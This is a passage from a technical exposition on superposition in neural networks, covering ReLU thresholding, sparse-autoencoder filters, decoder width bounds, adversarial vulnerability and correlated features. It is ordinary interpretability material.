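A ReLU with a bias of zero removes only negative readouts. A negative bias allows it to remove small positive ones as well. If the readout is $r$ and the bias is $-t$, the output is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(r - t) = \begin{cases} r - t & \text{if } r > t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Every readout below the threshold $t$ becomes zero, and every readout above it is reduced by $t$. The ReLU thus performs a one-sided form of what signal-processing engineers call soft thresholding. The usual form also moves large negative values toward zero.

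The subtraction also weakens real signals, an effect called shrinkage. In the earlier three-feature example, the bias of $-0.3$ reduced a correct value of 0.7 to 0.4, and it would remove a true value of 0.25 entirely.

### Longer directions

A network can partly offset the shrinkage by lengthening its feature directions. If the squared length is $s$, a feature that is active alone with value $x$ produces the output $\mathrm{ReLU}(sx - t)$. When $s = 1 + t$, a feature value of 1 produces an output of 1.

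For smaller values the correction is incomplete. With $t = 0.3$ and $s = 1.3$, a value of 0.7 comes out as 0.61, and anything below 0.23 still comes out as zero. Above that cutoff the output is too low by $t(1 - x)$. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average squared error is

$$\frac{t^2}{3(1+t)^2} .$$

A feature that is always either 0 or 1 avoids this error, because the network only has to return one nonzero value correctly.

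Longer directions also amplify interference. If two features both have squared length $s$, their overlap is $s$ times what it would be at unit length. A threshold $t$ therefore removes only interference that would have been below $t/s$ at unit length. With a bias of $-0.3$ and a squared length of 1.3, that limit is about 0.23.

### The best bias for the pentagon

In the pentagon, each feature has two neighbors with an overlap of 0.309, and the ReLU already removes the negative readouts of the two features on the far side. Suppose one feature is active, with a value $x$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Without a bias, each neighbor outputs $0.309x$ instead of 0, and the two squared errors add up to $2 \times 0.309^2/3 = 0.064$ on average.

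With a bias of $-t$ and a squared length of $s$, each neighbor outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.309\,s x - t)$. As long as $0.309s$ is larger than $t$, the two neighbors together have an average squared error of

$$\frac{2\,(0.309s - t)^3}{3 \times 0.309s} .$$

The table gives the errors for several combinations of bias and length.

| Bias | Squared length | Error on the active feature | Error on the two neighbors | Total |
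|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| −0.125 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.028 |
| −0.309 | 1 | 0.076 | 0 | 0.076 |
| −0.23 | 1.23 | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.018 |
| −0.282 | 1.370 | 0.011 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| −0.447 | 1.447 | 0.032 | 0 | 0.032 |

At unit length, silencing the neighbors completely is worse than leaving the interference alone, because the shrinkage produces an error of 0.076. With longer directions, complete silencing lowers the total error to 0.032, exactly half of the error without a bias. This requires a bias of $-0.447$ instead of $-0.309$, because the overlaps grow as well.

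A weaker bias that lets some interference through gives an even lower total error. Increasing the bias slightly from zero reduces the neighbors' error in proportion to $t$, while the shrinkage error grows only with $t^2$, so some bias always helps. Close to complete silencing, the neighbors' remaining error depends on the cube of a small number, so removing the last of it barely lowers the total, while the shrinkage error keeps growing. If the squared length is fixed at $1 + t$, the lowest total error is about 0.018, at a bias near $-0.23$.

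The network can lower its total error by returning slightly more than 1 for a value of 1. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* gives the joint optimum for the pentagon as a length of 1.170 (a squared length of 1.370) and a bias of $-0.282$. The outputs are then too low for values below 0.76 and too high above it, reaching 1.09 for a value of 1. The total error falls to 0.016, compared with an average error of 0.2 on these inputs for a network that keeps two of the five features and drops the others.

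This explains why the corners of trained pentagons lie outside the unit circle, as Elhage and colleagues observed. (They give the compensating length as $1/(1 - b_i)$. At the optimal bias this is 0.78 or 1.39, depending on the sign convention for the bias, and neither matches the exact value of 1.17.)

The best bias depends on how large the positive overlaps are. The square has no positive overlaps, so it needs no bias. In a hexagon, neighbors overlap by 0.5, and the best bias is $-0.618$ with a squared length of 1.744. The hexagon then outputs zero for any value below 0.35, compared with 0.21 for the pentagon, and its error per active feature is about three times the pentagon's.

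### Many small overlaps

In a wide layer, a feature usually receives interference from many small overlaps instead of two large ones. Under Guo and colleagues' normal approximation, $k$ active features of value 1 with random directions produce interference with variance $k/m$.

In a layer with 1,000 dimensions, 10 active features and 10,000 inactive ones, the standard deviation of the interference is $\sqrt{10/1000} = 0.1$. The expected number of false detections per input is 10,000 times the probability that a normal variable with this standard deviation exceeds the threshold.

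| Threshold | Standard deviations | Expected false detections per input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 228 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 13.5 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.003 |

At a threshold of 0.3, false detections outnumber the ten real features. At 0.5, only about one false detection occurs every 350 inputs. The number falls this steeply because the probability that a normal variable exceeds a threshold decreases faster than exponentially as the threshold rises.

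Low thresholds look better when measured by squared error, because most false detections exceed the threshold only slightly and soft thresholding leaves only that excess. In this layer, a plain ReLU with no bias gives the 10,000 inactive features a total squared error of about 50, which is five times the error of outputting zero everywhere. A threshold of 0.3 reduces the inactive features' error to 0.02.

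The main error is then on the ten active features, each of which loses 0.3. With unit-length directions, a bias of about $-0.24$ minimizes the total squared error, at 0.84. If the features are either 0 or 1, a bias near $-0.48$ with a squared length near 1.48 reduces the total to about 0.24. Most of the remaining error is interference on the active features, which the longer directions amplify.

A classical rule for removing noise from signals sets the threshold at $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln d}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $d$ is the number of values. The largest of $d$ independent normal values rarely exceeds this level. For 10,000 features, the threshold is 4.3 standard deviations, or 0.43 in the example, which gives about 0.09 false detections per input. The threshold depends much more on how many features are active than on how many are stored. Storing a million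 features raises it only to 0.53, while quadrupling the number of active features, $k$, doubles it.

The threshold must also stay below the signal, or it will remove real features too. For features of value 1, this requires

$$m > 2k \ln d .$$

In the example, the limit is about 54 active features. It applies to typical inputs and random directions, but an unlucky combination of features can cause errors with far fewer.

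### When the normal approximation fails

The normal approximation needs many independent contributions of similar size. It does not describe the pentagon, where a single active feature produces the same false readouts every time.

Even with random directions, an estimate that assumes a fixed number of active features $k$ can underestimate the number of false detections if $k$ varies between inputs. Suppose each of the 10,000 features is active independently with probability 0.001, so that 10 are active on average. The expected number of false detections at a threshold of 0.5 is then about 0.06, roughly 20 times the number for exactly 10 active features. Most of these errors come from the minority of inputs with 13 to 20 active features.

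Correlated features are a more serious problem. Among 10,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the ten that overlap most with a given feature have overlaps of about 0.1 each. If those ten features are active together, the given feature's readout is slightly above 1 even though it is absent, and no threshold would separate this false readout from a real one. This is extremely unlikely when features are independent, but it could be common if the ten features belong to the same topic.

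Prieto and colleagues say that, for sparse, weakly correlated features, a good solution has a bias that brings the average of $\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{interference} + b_i)$ close to zero while the squared length stays close to 1. The best pentagon, with a squared length of 1.37, shows that these two goals conflict when positive overlaps are large.

### Filters that do not shrink the signal

Shrinkage occurs because the bias both determines whether a feature counts as present and lowers its reported strength. Two other filters avoid this by leaving the readouts they keep unchanged. A jump ReLU sets readouts below a threshold $\theta$ to zero, and a top-k filter sets all but the $k$ largest readouts to zero.

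*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) derives all three filters from one problem. Given a readout $r$, choose an output $v \geq 0$ that minimizes $\tfrac12 (v - r)^2$ plus a penalty on activity. If the penalty is $\lambda v$, the solution is soft thresholding with threshold $\lambda$, which lowers every positive output by $\lambda$. If the penalty is a fixed $\lambda$ for any nonzero output, keeping $r$ adds $\lambda$ to the objective and dropping it adds $r^2/2$. The solution is therefore a jump ReLU, which keeps $r$ unchanged whenever it exceeds $\sqrt{2\lambda}$. A limit of $k$ nonzero outputs gives the top-k filter.

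In the pentagon with one active feature, a jump ReLU works best with unit directions and a threshold of 0.309. It sets both neighbors to zero, and its only error comes from also zeroing the active feature when its true value is below 0.309. The average squared error is $0.309^3/3 = 0.0098$, compared with 0.0158 for the best soft threshold. Keeping only the $k = 1$ largest readout gives no error, since the active feature always has the largest readout. But this works only because $k$ matches the number of active features. Keeping two readouts would always let one neighbor through, for an error of 0.032.

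In the example with 1,000 dimensions, a jump ReLU with a threshold of 0.5 has a total squared error of about 0.10, less than half that of the best soft threshold. Nearly all of this error comes from interference on the ten active features, which the jump ReLU doesn't remove. A jump ReLU needs a higher threshold than soft thresholding because any false readout that gets through keeps its full size. At a threshold of 0.3, its false detections alone have a squared error of about 1.5, compared with 0.02 for soft thresholding.

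### Evidence from sparse autoencoders

Most of the experimental evidence on these filters comes from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that researchers train to break a language model's activations into features. A sparse autoencoder projects an activation vector onto many thousands of learned directions, applies a filter, and rebuilds the vector from the few outputs that remain. It must therefore separate real features from interference, much as the toy model does.

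Early sparse autoencoders used a ReLU and added an L1 penalty to the loss, proportional to the sum of the ReLU outputs. This penalty shrinks the outputs even when perfect reconstruction is possible. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a single feature with a true value of 1 and a penalty weight of 1. The loss for an output $f$ is $(1 - f)^2 + f$, which is lowest at $f = 1/2$.

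Their gated design uses a threshold to determine which features are active and a separate calculation to estimate their strength. The penalty applies only to the threshold step. Because the two parts share their reading directions, the result is equivalent to a jump ReLU. In typical settings, the design removed the shrinkage and needed about half as many active features for similar reconstruction quality.

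Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, tested how much shrinkage matters. They froze the features a trained autoencoder had selected for each input, then searched for the output strengths that gave the best reconstruction. The strengths rose on average in ReLU autoencoders, as expected if the penalty had shrunk them, but not in top-k autoencoders. The adjustment closed only part of the gap in reconstruction error between the two types, so top-k autoencoders must also have selected features, or learned directions, that were better for reconstruction.

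Top-k autoencoders also seemed to have fewer false detections. Gao and colleagues automatically described each feature by the word patterns that activate it. These descriptions captured more than 1.5 times as many of the activations for top-k features as for ReLU features, with only slightly lower precision. This evidence is indirect because nobody knows the true features of a language model, so false detections cannot be counted as they can in a toy model.

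A jump ReLU is harder to train because a small change in the threshold usually doesn't change the output for a given input, so the ordinary gradient gives no information about where the threshold should be. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) estimated the gradient from readouts that fell within a narrow window around the threshold. The paper compared jump ReLU, gated and top-k autoencoders, each with about 131,000 features, on the language model Gemma 2 9B. For the same number of active features, the jump ReLU consistently reconstructed activations better than the gated design and at least as well as top-k. Human raters found the features from all three about equally interpretable.

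The choice between a threshold and a fixed count remains open. Gao and colleagues consider it a weakness of top-k that every token must use exactly $k$ features, regardless of the token's complexity. A threshold lets the number vary. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) mentions this flexibility, but chooses the jump ReLU for Qwen3 models mainly because of the jump ReLU's earlier results on Gemma.

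When readouts are noisy, the number of active features is easier to control by fixing it than by learning thresholds. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) added random noise to the readouts during training and set a target of 256 active features. At the two highest noise levels, autoencoders with learned thresholds had only 122 and 203, because the noise pushed readouts below the thresholds faster than training could lower the thresholds. Top-k autoencoders kept the number fixed by design. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, still describes both approaches.

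All of these filters discard negative readouts. Zhu and colleagues argue that this splits features with two natural ends, such as male and female, into separate halves. They propose keeping the $k$ readouts with the largest absolute values. In tests on four language models, this gave better reconstructions than the standard top-k and jump ReLU filters, but it no longer removes interference simply because it is negative.

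These results show that tools for reading a network from outside work better when they detect a feature and estimate its strength separately. But the layers of language models do not normally contain jump ReLUs or top-k filters. Many use smooth activation functions, which a later section covers.

### Starting training with a negative bias

Biases can also influence which solution training finds. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) studied networks that had to recover 512 features from 64 numbers. A fixed random matrix produced these numbers, so training could not change the feature directions, only how the networks read them. Each network had a layer of ReLU neurons, usually 1,024, followed by a linear layer. Each feature was active with probability $1/64$, so eight were active on average.

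When the biases started near zero, the number of monosemantic neurons, which respond to only one feature, depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. Networks trained at different rates reached the same loss, but some had mostly polysemantic neurons while others had hundreds of monosemantic ones. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each. These monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, whereas the most polysemantic neurons had positive biases.

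Jermyn and colleagues therefore tried starting all the biases near $-1$. No neuron is active at first, so the gradient is zero and training cannot begin. They made the biases decay slowly toward zero until neurons began to activate, and switched the decay off for the second half of training. The networks then reached highly monosemantic solutions at every learning rate tested, with a similar loss.

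The exact starting value mattered little as long as it was below about $-\sqrt{p}$, or $-0.125$ for these features. This is roughly the size of a typical neuron's input at the start of training. The networks had between 0.6 and 1 monosemantic neurons per feature below that level, but the number dropped sharply above it.

The monosemantic neurons worked as soft thresholds. A feature with one such neuron typically produced almost no output until its value reached about 0.4. Above that, the output rose quickly but stayed slightly below the true value. When features were four times as rare, the threshold fell to about 0.3 and the outputs came closer to the true values. This happened because fewer features were active at once, so a moderate readout was more likely to come from the feature itself than from interference.

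Some of this shrinkage is therefore useful. A network minimizes squared error by outputting the average value of a feature given its readout, and that average includes cases where the feature is absent and the readout is only interference.

Some features had two monosemantic neurons. Each ReLU adds one bend to the output, so the combined output of two neurons can stay at zero for small readouts, rise steeply for medium ones and nearly match the true value for large ones. This roughly approximates a jump ReLU. Having more neurons than features thus allows a network to reduce shrinkage without a different activation function.

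Even the most monosemantic networks had about 65 polysemantic neurons, one more than the number of input dimensions. Together, these neurons acted as an almost linear readout that slightly raised each feature's output in proportion to its value.

How much a negative initial bias helped depended on the setting. With 256 to 512 neurons, networks that started with negative biases had a slightly higher loss than those that started near zero, but with more than 512 their loss was slightly lower. On a harder task, computing the absolute values of the features, a negative initial bias was not enough without slower decay or a higher learning rate. The monosemantic solutions became rarer once about 16 features (a quarter of the number of input dimensions) were active at a time, and had almost disappeared at about 128.

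## When several features are active at once

Thresholds discard small readouts and keep large ones. This works when the network only has to recognize that a feature is absent. But when two overlapping features are both active, both readouts may be large and wrong.

### Alternating and simultaneous interference

A ReLU can repair alternating interference, where only one of two features is present, but not simultaneous interference, where both are. If two independent features are each present with probability $p = 0.01$, alternating interference occurs on $2p(1-p) = 1.98$ percent of inputs and simultaneous interference on $p^2 = 0.01$ percent.

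Suppose both features are either 0 or 1, and their unit directions have an overlap of 0.3. The first feature's readout is 0.3 if only the second is active, 1 if only the first is active, and 1.3 if both are. To deal with alternating interference, the network must separate 0.3 from 1. A ReLU with a bias of $-0.3$ and its output divided by 0.7 maps them to 0 and 1. To deal with simultaneous interference, the network must give the same output for 1 and 1.3, but this ReLU gives 1 and 1.43. A ReLU keeps rising above its threshold, so it cannot give medium and high readouts the same output. With an overlap of $-0.3$, a ReLU with no bias removes the false readout of $-0.3$ but leaves the readout for two active features at 0.7.

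A second neuron can flatten the response. For a readout $r$, the combination

$$\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(r - 0.3) - \mathrm{ReLU}(r - 1)}{0.7}$$

gives 0, 1 and 1 in the three cases with positive overlap. This works only because the features are on or off. If their values varied continuously, the flat part would erase real differences, and a small true value would look the same as interference from a strong neighbor. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* therefore expects binary features to share dimensions more easily. It points to toy networks that memorized binary data and fitted many more features into two dimensions than the five typical of continuous ones. Memorized examples also never occur together, however, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of binary values.

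Different word sequences of the same length never end at the same position, so their features are not active at once and cannot interfere in this way. The same paper found a likely case of such sequences sharing neurons in a trained language model, Pythia 1B. Three neurons in an early layer respond to the compound "social security", but each also responds to many unrelated word sequences. The sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination the researchers observed.

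The rate $p^2$ is the chance that one particular pair of features is active together. With 10,000 independent features and $p = 0.001$, when one feature is active, at least one other is active 99.995 percent of the time. How much this interferes with the readout depends on how the overlaps are distributed. Suppose 5,000 dimensions store 10,000 on/off features, ten of which are active. If the features form antipodal pairs, an active feature's partner is also active about once in 1,100 inputs, and the two then cancel, so the network detects neither. If all overlaps are about 0.01 in size, with mixed signs, every active feature typically receives interference of about 0.03. The average squared error on an active feature's readout is about 0.0009 in both cases, but with antipodal pairs it all comes from rare, complete failures.

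### Combinations that no decoder can separate

Those failures cannot be repaired because the activations no longer contain the answer. In the triangle, $h$ is zero when all three features have the same value $t$, as it was in the pentagon with all five active, so this input can't be distinguished from an empty one. Shi and colleagues add that the error grows without limit as $t$ grows.

In general, two different inputs $x$ and $x'$ collide in this way when $W(x - x') = 0$. With more features than dimensions, some nonzero differences always satisfy this equation, but they matter only if both inputs can occur. For the triangle, these differences are the multiples of $(1, 1, 1)$. Two different non-negative inputs cannot differ by such a multiple if each has at least one absent feature. So no two different inputs with at most two active features produce the same activations.

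The ReLU nevertheless makes errors on these inputs. In the earlier example with values 1.0, 0.4 and 0, the readouts were 0.8, $-0.1$ and $-0.7$, and the ReLU output was 0.8, 0 and 0. The second feature is missing from the output, but its value can still be recovered from $h$. Subtracting the lowest readout from all three and multiplying by $2/3$ gives the original values, 1.0, 0.4 and 0. This decoder succeeds because it compares the readouts with each other, while the ReLU treats each one separately.

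An antipodal pair loses information when both features are active. Values of 0.7 and 0.4 give $h = 0.3$, the same as a value of 0.3 for the first feature alone. In the pentagon, features 1 and 3 at value 1 produce the same activations as feature 2 alone at value 0.618. If the pentagon's features can only be 0 or 1, this overlap cannot occur. Of the 32 possible on/off combinations, only all-off and all-on then produce the same activations.

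Different activations help only if a decoder with limited precision can tell them apart. Shi and colleagues note that if each of $m$ activations lies between $-R$ and $R$ and the decoder can resolve steps of size $\delta$, it can distinguish at most $(1 + 2R/\delta)^m$ cases. There are about $3 \times 10^{33}$ ways to choose 10 active features out of 10,000. With 16 distinguishable levels per dimension, 28 dimensions are enough to give each choice its own activations. A layer with 1,000 dimensions has far more than that, so in practice the decoder's ability to use the dimensions matters more than their number.

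### How many dimensions each decoder needs

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, analyzed the simplest decoder, a single linear map. They allow any feature directions and any readout vectors, but require the error on every feature to stay below $\varepsilon$ for every input with at most $k$ active features, whose values lie between $-1$ and 1. As an earlier section mentioned, a width of order $k^2 \log d / \varepsilon^2$ is enough. They also prove that, for a fixed $\varepsilon$, the width must be at least of order

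$$\frac{k^2}{\log k} \log \frac{d}{k} .$$

The factor $k^2$ comes from bounding the worst-case interference. If all overlaps are smaller than $\varepsilon/k$, the total interference from $k$ active features cannot exceed $\varepsilon$. Random directions have overlaps below $\mu$ once the width is of order $\log d / \mu^2$, so setting $\mu = \varepsilon/k$ gives a sufficient width of order $k^2 \log d / \varepsilon^2$.

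The lower bound must also hold for untied readouts. The matrix $V^T W$ has rank at most $m$ and entries close to 1 on its diagonal. A theorem of Noga Alon shows that such a matrix must have a large off-diagonal entry if its rank is too low. Garg and colleagues apply the theorem to every sufficiently large subset of features and find an interfering pair in each. Turán's theorem, a result about the number of connections in a graph, then implies that at least $2k$ features disturb one readout by more than $\varepsilon/k$ each. At least $k$ of these disturbances have the same sign, so an input that activates those $k$ features pushes the error above $\varepsilon$.

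Sparse optimization, the method of compressed sensing, needs a width of only about $k \log(d/k)$. It finds the feature vector $x$ with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that satisfy $Wx = h$. Subtracting the lowest readout in the triangle is a small example, since it removes as much of $(1, 1, 1)$ as possible without making any value negative. Exact recovery is guaranteed if the decoder has access to $W$ and $W$ roughly preserves the length of every vector with at most $2k$ nonzero entries. This second condition rules out collisions between inputs with at most $k$ active features. The decoder must also solve an optimization problem for each input, which one network layer cannot do in general.

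Garg and colleagues prove that the lower bound for linear decoders also holds for a linear map followed by a bias and a ReLU. Their proof assumes that features are 0 or 1, that $k$ is below $\sqrt{d}$, and that each output must be positive exactly when its feature is present. The linear readout must then be higher on every input that contains the feature than on any input that does not, because a ReLU never reverses the order of two readouts. A threshold on the linear readout would therefore detect the feature just as well. Shi and colleagues write that the linear lower bound does not apply to decoders with additional nonlinear computation, which is true of sparse optimization but not of a ReLU under these conditions.

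This result is consistent with the success of the ReLU in small toy models. The bound describes how the required width grows with $k$ when every combination must work, but training minimizes an average error and can leave large errors on rare combinations.

Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, calculated how much easier the typical case is. The calculation fixes a set of $k$ active features and then draws all feature directions at random. Without other noise, a tied linear readout keeps every error below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if

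$$m \geq \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2} \ln \frac{2d}{\delta} .$$

For 10 active features out of 10,000 and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, this gives about 1,160 dimensions for a 99 percent chance of success. The random construction of Garg and colleagues, which works for every combination of active features, needs about 14,700, so storing the 10,000 features at right angles would take fewer dimensions. In Vompa's simulations, with 40,000 trials per setting and between 2 and 24 active features, the normal approximation from the previous section predicted the failure rate well once failures were rare.

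The table summarizes how the width grows, leaving out constant factors and the dependence on $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$.

| Decoder | What it must recover | Width |
|---|---|---|
| One linear map | Every combination of $k$ features | At least $(k^2/\log k)\log(d/k)$; $k^2 \log d$ is enough |
| Linear map, bias and ReLU | Every combination of $k$ on/off features | At least $(k^2/\log k)\log(d/k)$ |
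| One linear map, random directions | A given combination, with high probability | $k \log d$ is enough |
| Sparse optimization | Every combination of $k$ features | $k \log(d/k)$ is enough |

Several simple steps can approximate sparse optimization. Matching pursuit, for example, picks the feature with the highest readout, subtracts its contribution from $h$ and reads the remainder. In the triangle with values 1.0, 0.4 and 0, it first picks feature 1, whose readout is 0.8. The readouts of the remainder are 0, 0.3 and $-0.3$, so it picks feature 2 next. Fitting both features together then recovers their values exactly. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement related iterative decoders. Language models could therefore store features too densely for an ordinary sparse autoencoder to read in its single step, but the proof does not show that trained models do this.

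### Inputs chosen to add up interference

With a 1 percent failure rate in the example above, more than $10^{31}$ combinations of ten features would still cause errors. Ordinary inputs may almost never contain these combinations, but an attacker can search for them. In a tied readout, changing the feature values by a vector $\Delta$ changes readout $i$ by the inner product of $\Delta$ with row $i$ of $W^T W$. For a fixed length of $\Delta$, the change is largest when $\Delta$ points along that row, where it is proportional to the row's length.

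If the feature directions have unit length, the row's squared length is 1 plus the sum of the feature's squared overlaps with the other features, which is the reciprocal of the feature's capacity. The row has length 1 if there is no overlap. In a tight frame with five features per dimension, an attacker can therefore move any readout $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2, times as far as without superposition. The attack also gives absent features negative values, which never occur in the toy model's training data, if their overlap with the target is negative. Multiplying a negative value by a negative overlap produces positive interference, which the ReLU does not remove.

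Elhage and colleagues used this attack in the experiment where vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. They limited the perturbation to 10 percent of the average input's length. They had first tried to find attacks by gradient descent, but on very sparse inputs the ReLUs output zero about 99 percent of the time, leaving almost no gradient. So they calculated the best attack on each feature and used the most harmful one. Vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension, as expected from the row lengths. But they hesitated to say how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice, since other theories explain them without it.

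*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* extended the test to 30 toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, trained with feature probabilities from 1 down to 0.1. Under Elhage and colleagues' attack, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99. Under a one-step gradient attack, vulnerability also rose overall with features per dimension, but it dropped where the networks used antipodal pairs. Gorton and Lewis don't explain this drop, but it suggests that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

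These experiments control superposition by making features rarer, which also changes the inputs under attack. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should work against their result, because fewer active features leave fewer ReLUs open to an attack. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also studies the connection between superposition and adversarial attacks, using toy models and public datasets.

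### Does robust training remove superposition?

If interference makes networks vulnerable, training them to resist attacks should reduce it. Elhage and colleagues found that this adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminating it took perturbations as large as 80 percent of the input's length. Gorton and Lewis trained their toy networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs, with perturbations of 10 percent. These networks stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary ones, and in the pair they compared in detail, features in the robust network overlapped about half as much on average. Robust networks were often harder to attack than expected from their remaining superposition.

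They then examined versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, trained against perturbations of different sizes. Nobody knows this network's true features, so they trained sparse autoencoders on its activations and used the reconstruction error as an indirect measure of superposition. With the same number of active autoencoder features, the more robust versions had lower errors. This fits their hypothesis, but activations that vary in fewer directions would also be easier to reconstruct, even if the feature directions overlapped just as much.

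Gorton and Lewis also counted how many autoencoder features were active on attacked images. In the last stage of ResNet18, an attack built up over many steps raised the average from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack raised it only to 128. Interference could explain the large increase, but so could the unusual activations that a strong attack produces, since an autoencoder may need many features to describe them.

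Ilyas and colleagues propose a rival theory that classifiers rely on patterns that are useful on clean images but fragile under small perturbations. Elimadi combines the two explanations, proposing that adversarial training discards fragile features and that superposition falls because the network has fewer features to store. If so, a fall in superposition after adversarial training does not by itself show that interference caused the original vulnerability.

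Elimadi's main evidence is the experiment described earlier, in which adversarial training kept only the 30 strong features out of 100. When each feature was absent 88 or 90 percent of the time, ordinary training kept all 100, so the difference must come from the attacks. But the other 70 features may have been dropped because they were weak rather than because of interference, especially since missing a strong feature adds about 900 times as much squared error as missing a weak one. A clearer test would use features of equal size that differ only in their overlaps.

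## When correlated features make interference useful

When features are independent, interference is an error that a network must avoid or filter out, because the other features carry no information about the one being read. But features in real data are often correlated, and then interference from the other features can supply part of the correct value.

Suppose two features always have the same value $x$, and the network has one dimension. It can store both in the same direction with $w_1 = w_2 = 1/\sqrt{2}$. Then $h = \sqrt{2}\,x$, and both readouts equal $x$ for every $x$, without a bias or a ReLU. Each readout is half signal and half interference, since the overlap $w_1 w_2$ is $1/2$. An antipodal pair, which works well for rare independent features, would be useless here because $h$ would always be zero.

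Interference can also help when features are only partly correlated. If both features have variance $\sigma^2$ and their correlation is $\rho$, a linear network that stores them in the same direction has a total squared error of $\sigma^2(1 - \rho)$, compared with $\sigma^2$ if it drops one. The errors are equal when the features are uncorrelated, but sharing a direction gives a lower error for any positive correlation.

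### Interference in proportion to the signal

Prieto and colleagues derive the general case. Measure each feature from its average, which the best bias allows in a linear network, and let $e_i = x_i - x'_i$ be the error on feature $i$. With a tied readout, the output is $\|w_i\|^2 x_i$ plus interference, so

$$\text{interference}_i = (1 - \|w_i\|^2)\, x_i - e_i .$$

Suppose the features vary only within a subspace of at most $m$ dimensions. A linear network can project onto that subspace and reproduce every input exactly. Then $e_i = 0$ and the interference is $(1 - \|w_i\|^2)\, x_i$. This interference is proportional to the feature's own value, and adding it to the signal $\|w_i\|^2 x_i$ gives exactly $x_i$.

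The squared lengths $\|w_i\|^2$ are the diagonal entries of a projection matrix, so they add up to $m$ and average $m/d$. For example, if 12 features vary within a plane, the signal makes up on average a sixth of a feature's value, and interference makes up the rest.

This works only while the correlations hold. In the example with two equal features, an input containing only the first feature, with value 1, would give a readout of $1/2$ for both. Real data also rarely fit exactly into $m$ dimensions, and the variance along the remaining principal directions becomes error.

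Prieto and colleagues distinguish two kinds of superposition. A feature is in linear superposition if a linear decoder can recover it within the chosen tolerance, and in non-linear superposition if only a nonlinear decoder can. The two equal features are in linear superposition. Two rare, independent features in an antipodal pair are in non-linear superposition, because no linear decoder recovers more than half of their variance. Shi and colleagues point out that the underlying definition of superposition can also apply to a set of $m$ or fewer features, so linear superposition does not imply that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

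### Correlated features in the toy model

Elhage and colleagues had already studied correlated features in their toy model. They grouped features into sets whose members were always active together but had independent values. The networks kept the features of a set orthogonal if there was room. With less room, they placed the features close together, and with even less, they merged them into a single direction. When only one feature of a set could be active at a time, the features tended to have negative overlaps.

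Correlated features tended strongly towards orthogonal directions. In a larger network with two sets of correlated features, the features within each set were nearly orthogonal, so they hardly interfered with each other, even though the network as a whole was in superposition.

Merging two features saves space but loses the difference between their values. If the values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a linear readout of the merged pair has a squared error of $p/12$. Dropping one feature instead gives an error of $p/3 - p^2/4$, about four times as much when $p$ is small.

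Another experiment used three pairs of correlated features in two dimensions. When the features were very sparse, they formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. As the features became less sparse, each pair gradually merged, and when they were very dense, the solution matched principal component analysis.

### Twelve features on a circle

Prieto and colleagues studied richer correlations in their 12-feature experiment. The features are on or off and are modeled on the months of the year, each with a position on a circle. To generate an input, they pick a random angle, and features closer to that angle are more likely to be active. At their default settings, a feature is active with probability of about 0.95 when the angle matches its position and 0.001 when the angle is on the opposite side. On average, about four features are active at once, so the data are not very sparse.

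The correlation between two features depends only on their distance around the circle. The principal directions of such data are sines and cosines, and the first two place the features in order around a circle. A linear network learned this arrangement. The ReLU network largely learned the same arrangement with fewer than six dimensions, but used antipodal pairs with six to ten.

Antipodal pairs avoid positive overlap, and they also suit these data because features on opposite sides of the circle rarely occur together. At the default settings, both features in a pair are active on about 0.5 percent of inputs, compared with 13 percent if they were independent. With 12 dimensions, every feature had its own dimension and the circle disappeared.

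The researchers also tried features arranged in a figure eight and on a sphere. Again, the linear and ReLU networks learned similar overlaps in two and three dimensions but differed at larger widths.

### Words from Wikipedia

The main experiments used real text from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The features were the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding function words such as prepositions. Each input recorded which of these words appeared in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. The toy model's ReLU network was trained on about 1.6 million of these inputs.

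With 200 dimensions, the word directions formed clusters by meaning, such as sports, verbs and proper names. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but reappeared when the researchers added weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle in calendar order. Clusters and circles also appeared with text from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and in a small transformer trained to predict which words had already appeared in a passage.

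Comparing a word's output in real contexts with its output when it is the only word in the input gives more direct evidence that interference helps. "Christmas" alone had an output of 0.2 instead of 1. In 81 percent of the validation inputs that contained it, interference from words such as "December" brought the output closer to 1. Interference also helped in 81 percent of the validation inputs that contained "Beatles", which the network could hardly recover when it appeared alone.

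A cluster alone is weaker evidence, because even words with recovery scores ($R^2$) below 0.3 formed clusters by meaning. The network had learned which words tend to occur together but could not reliably detect whether a particular one was present.

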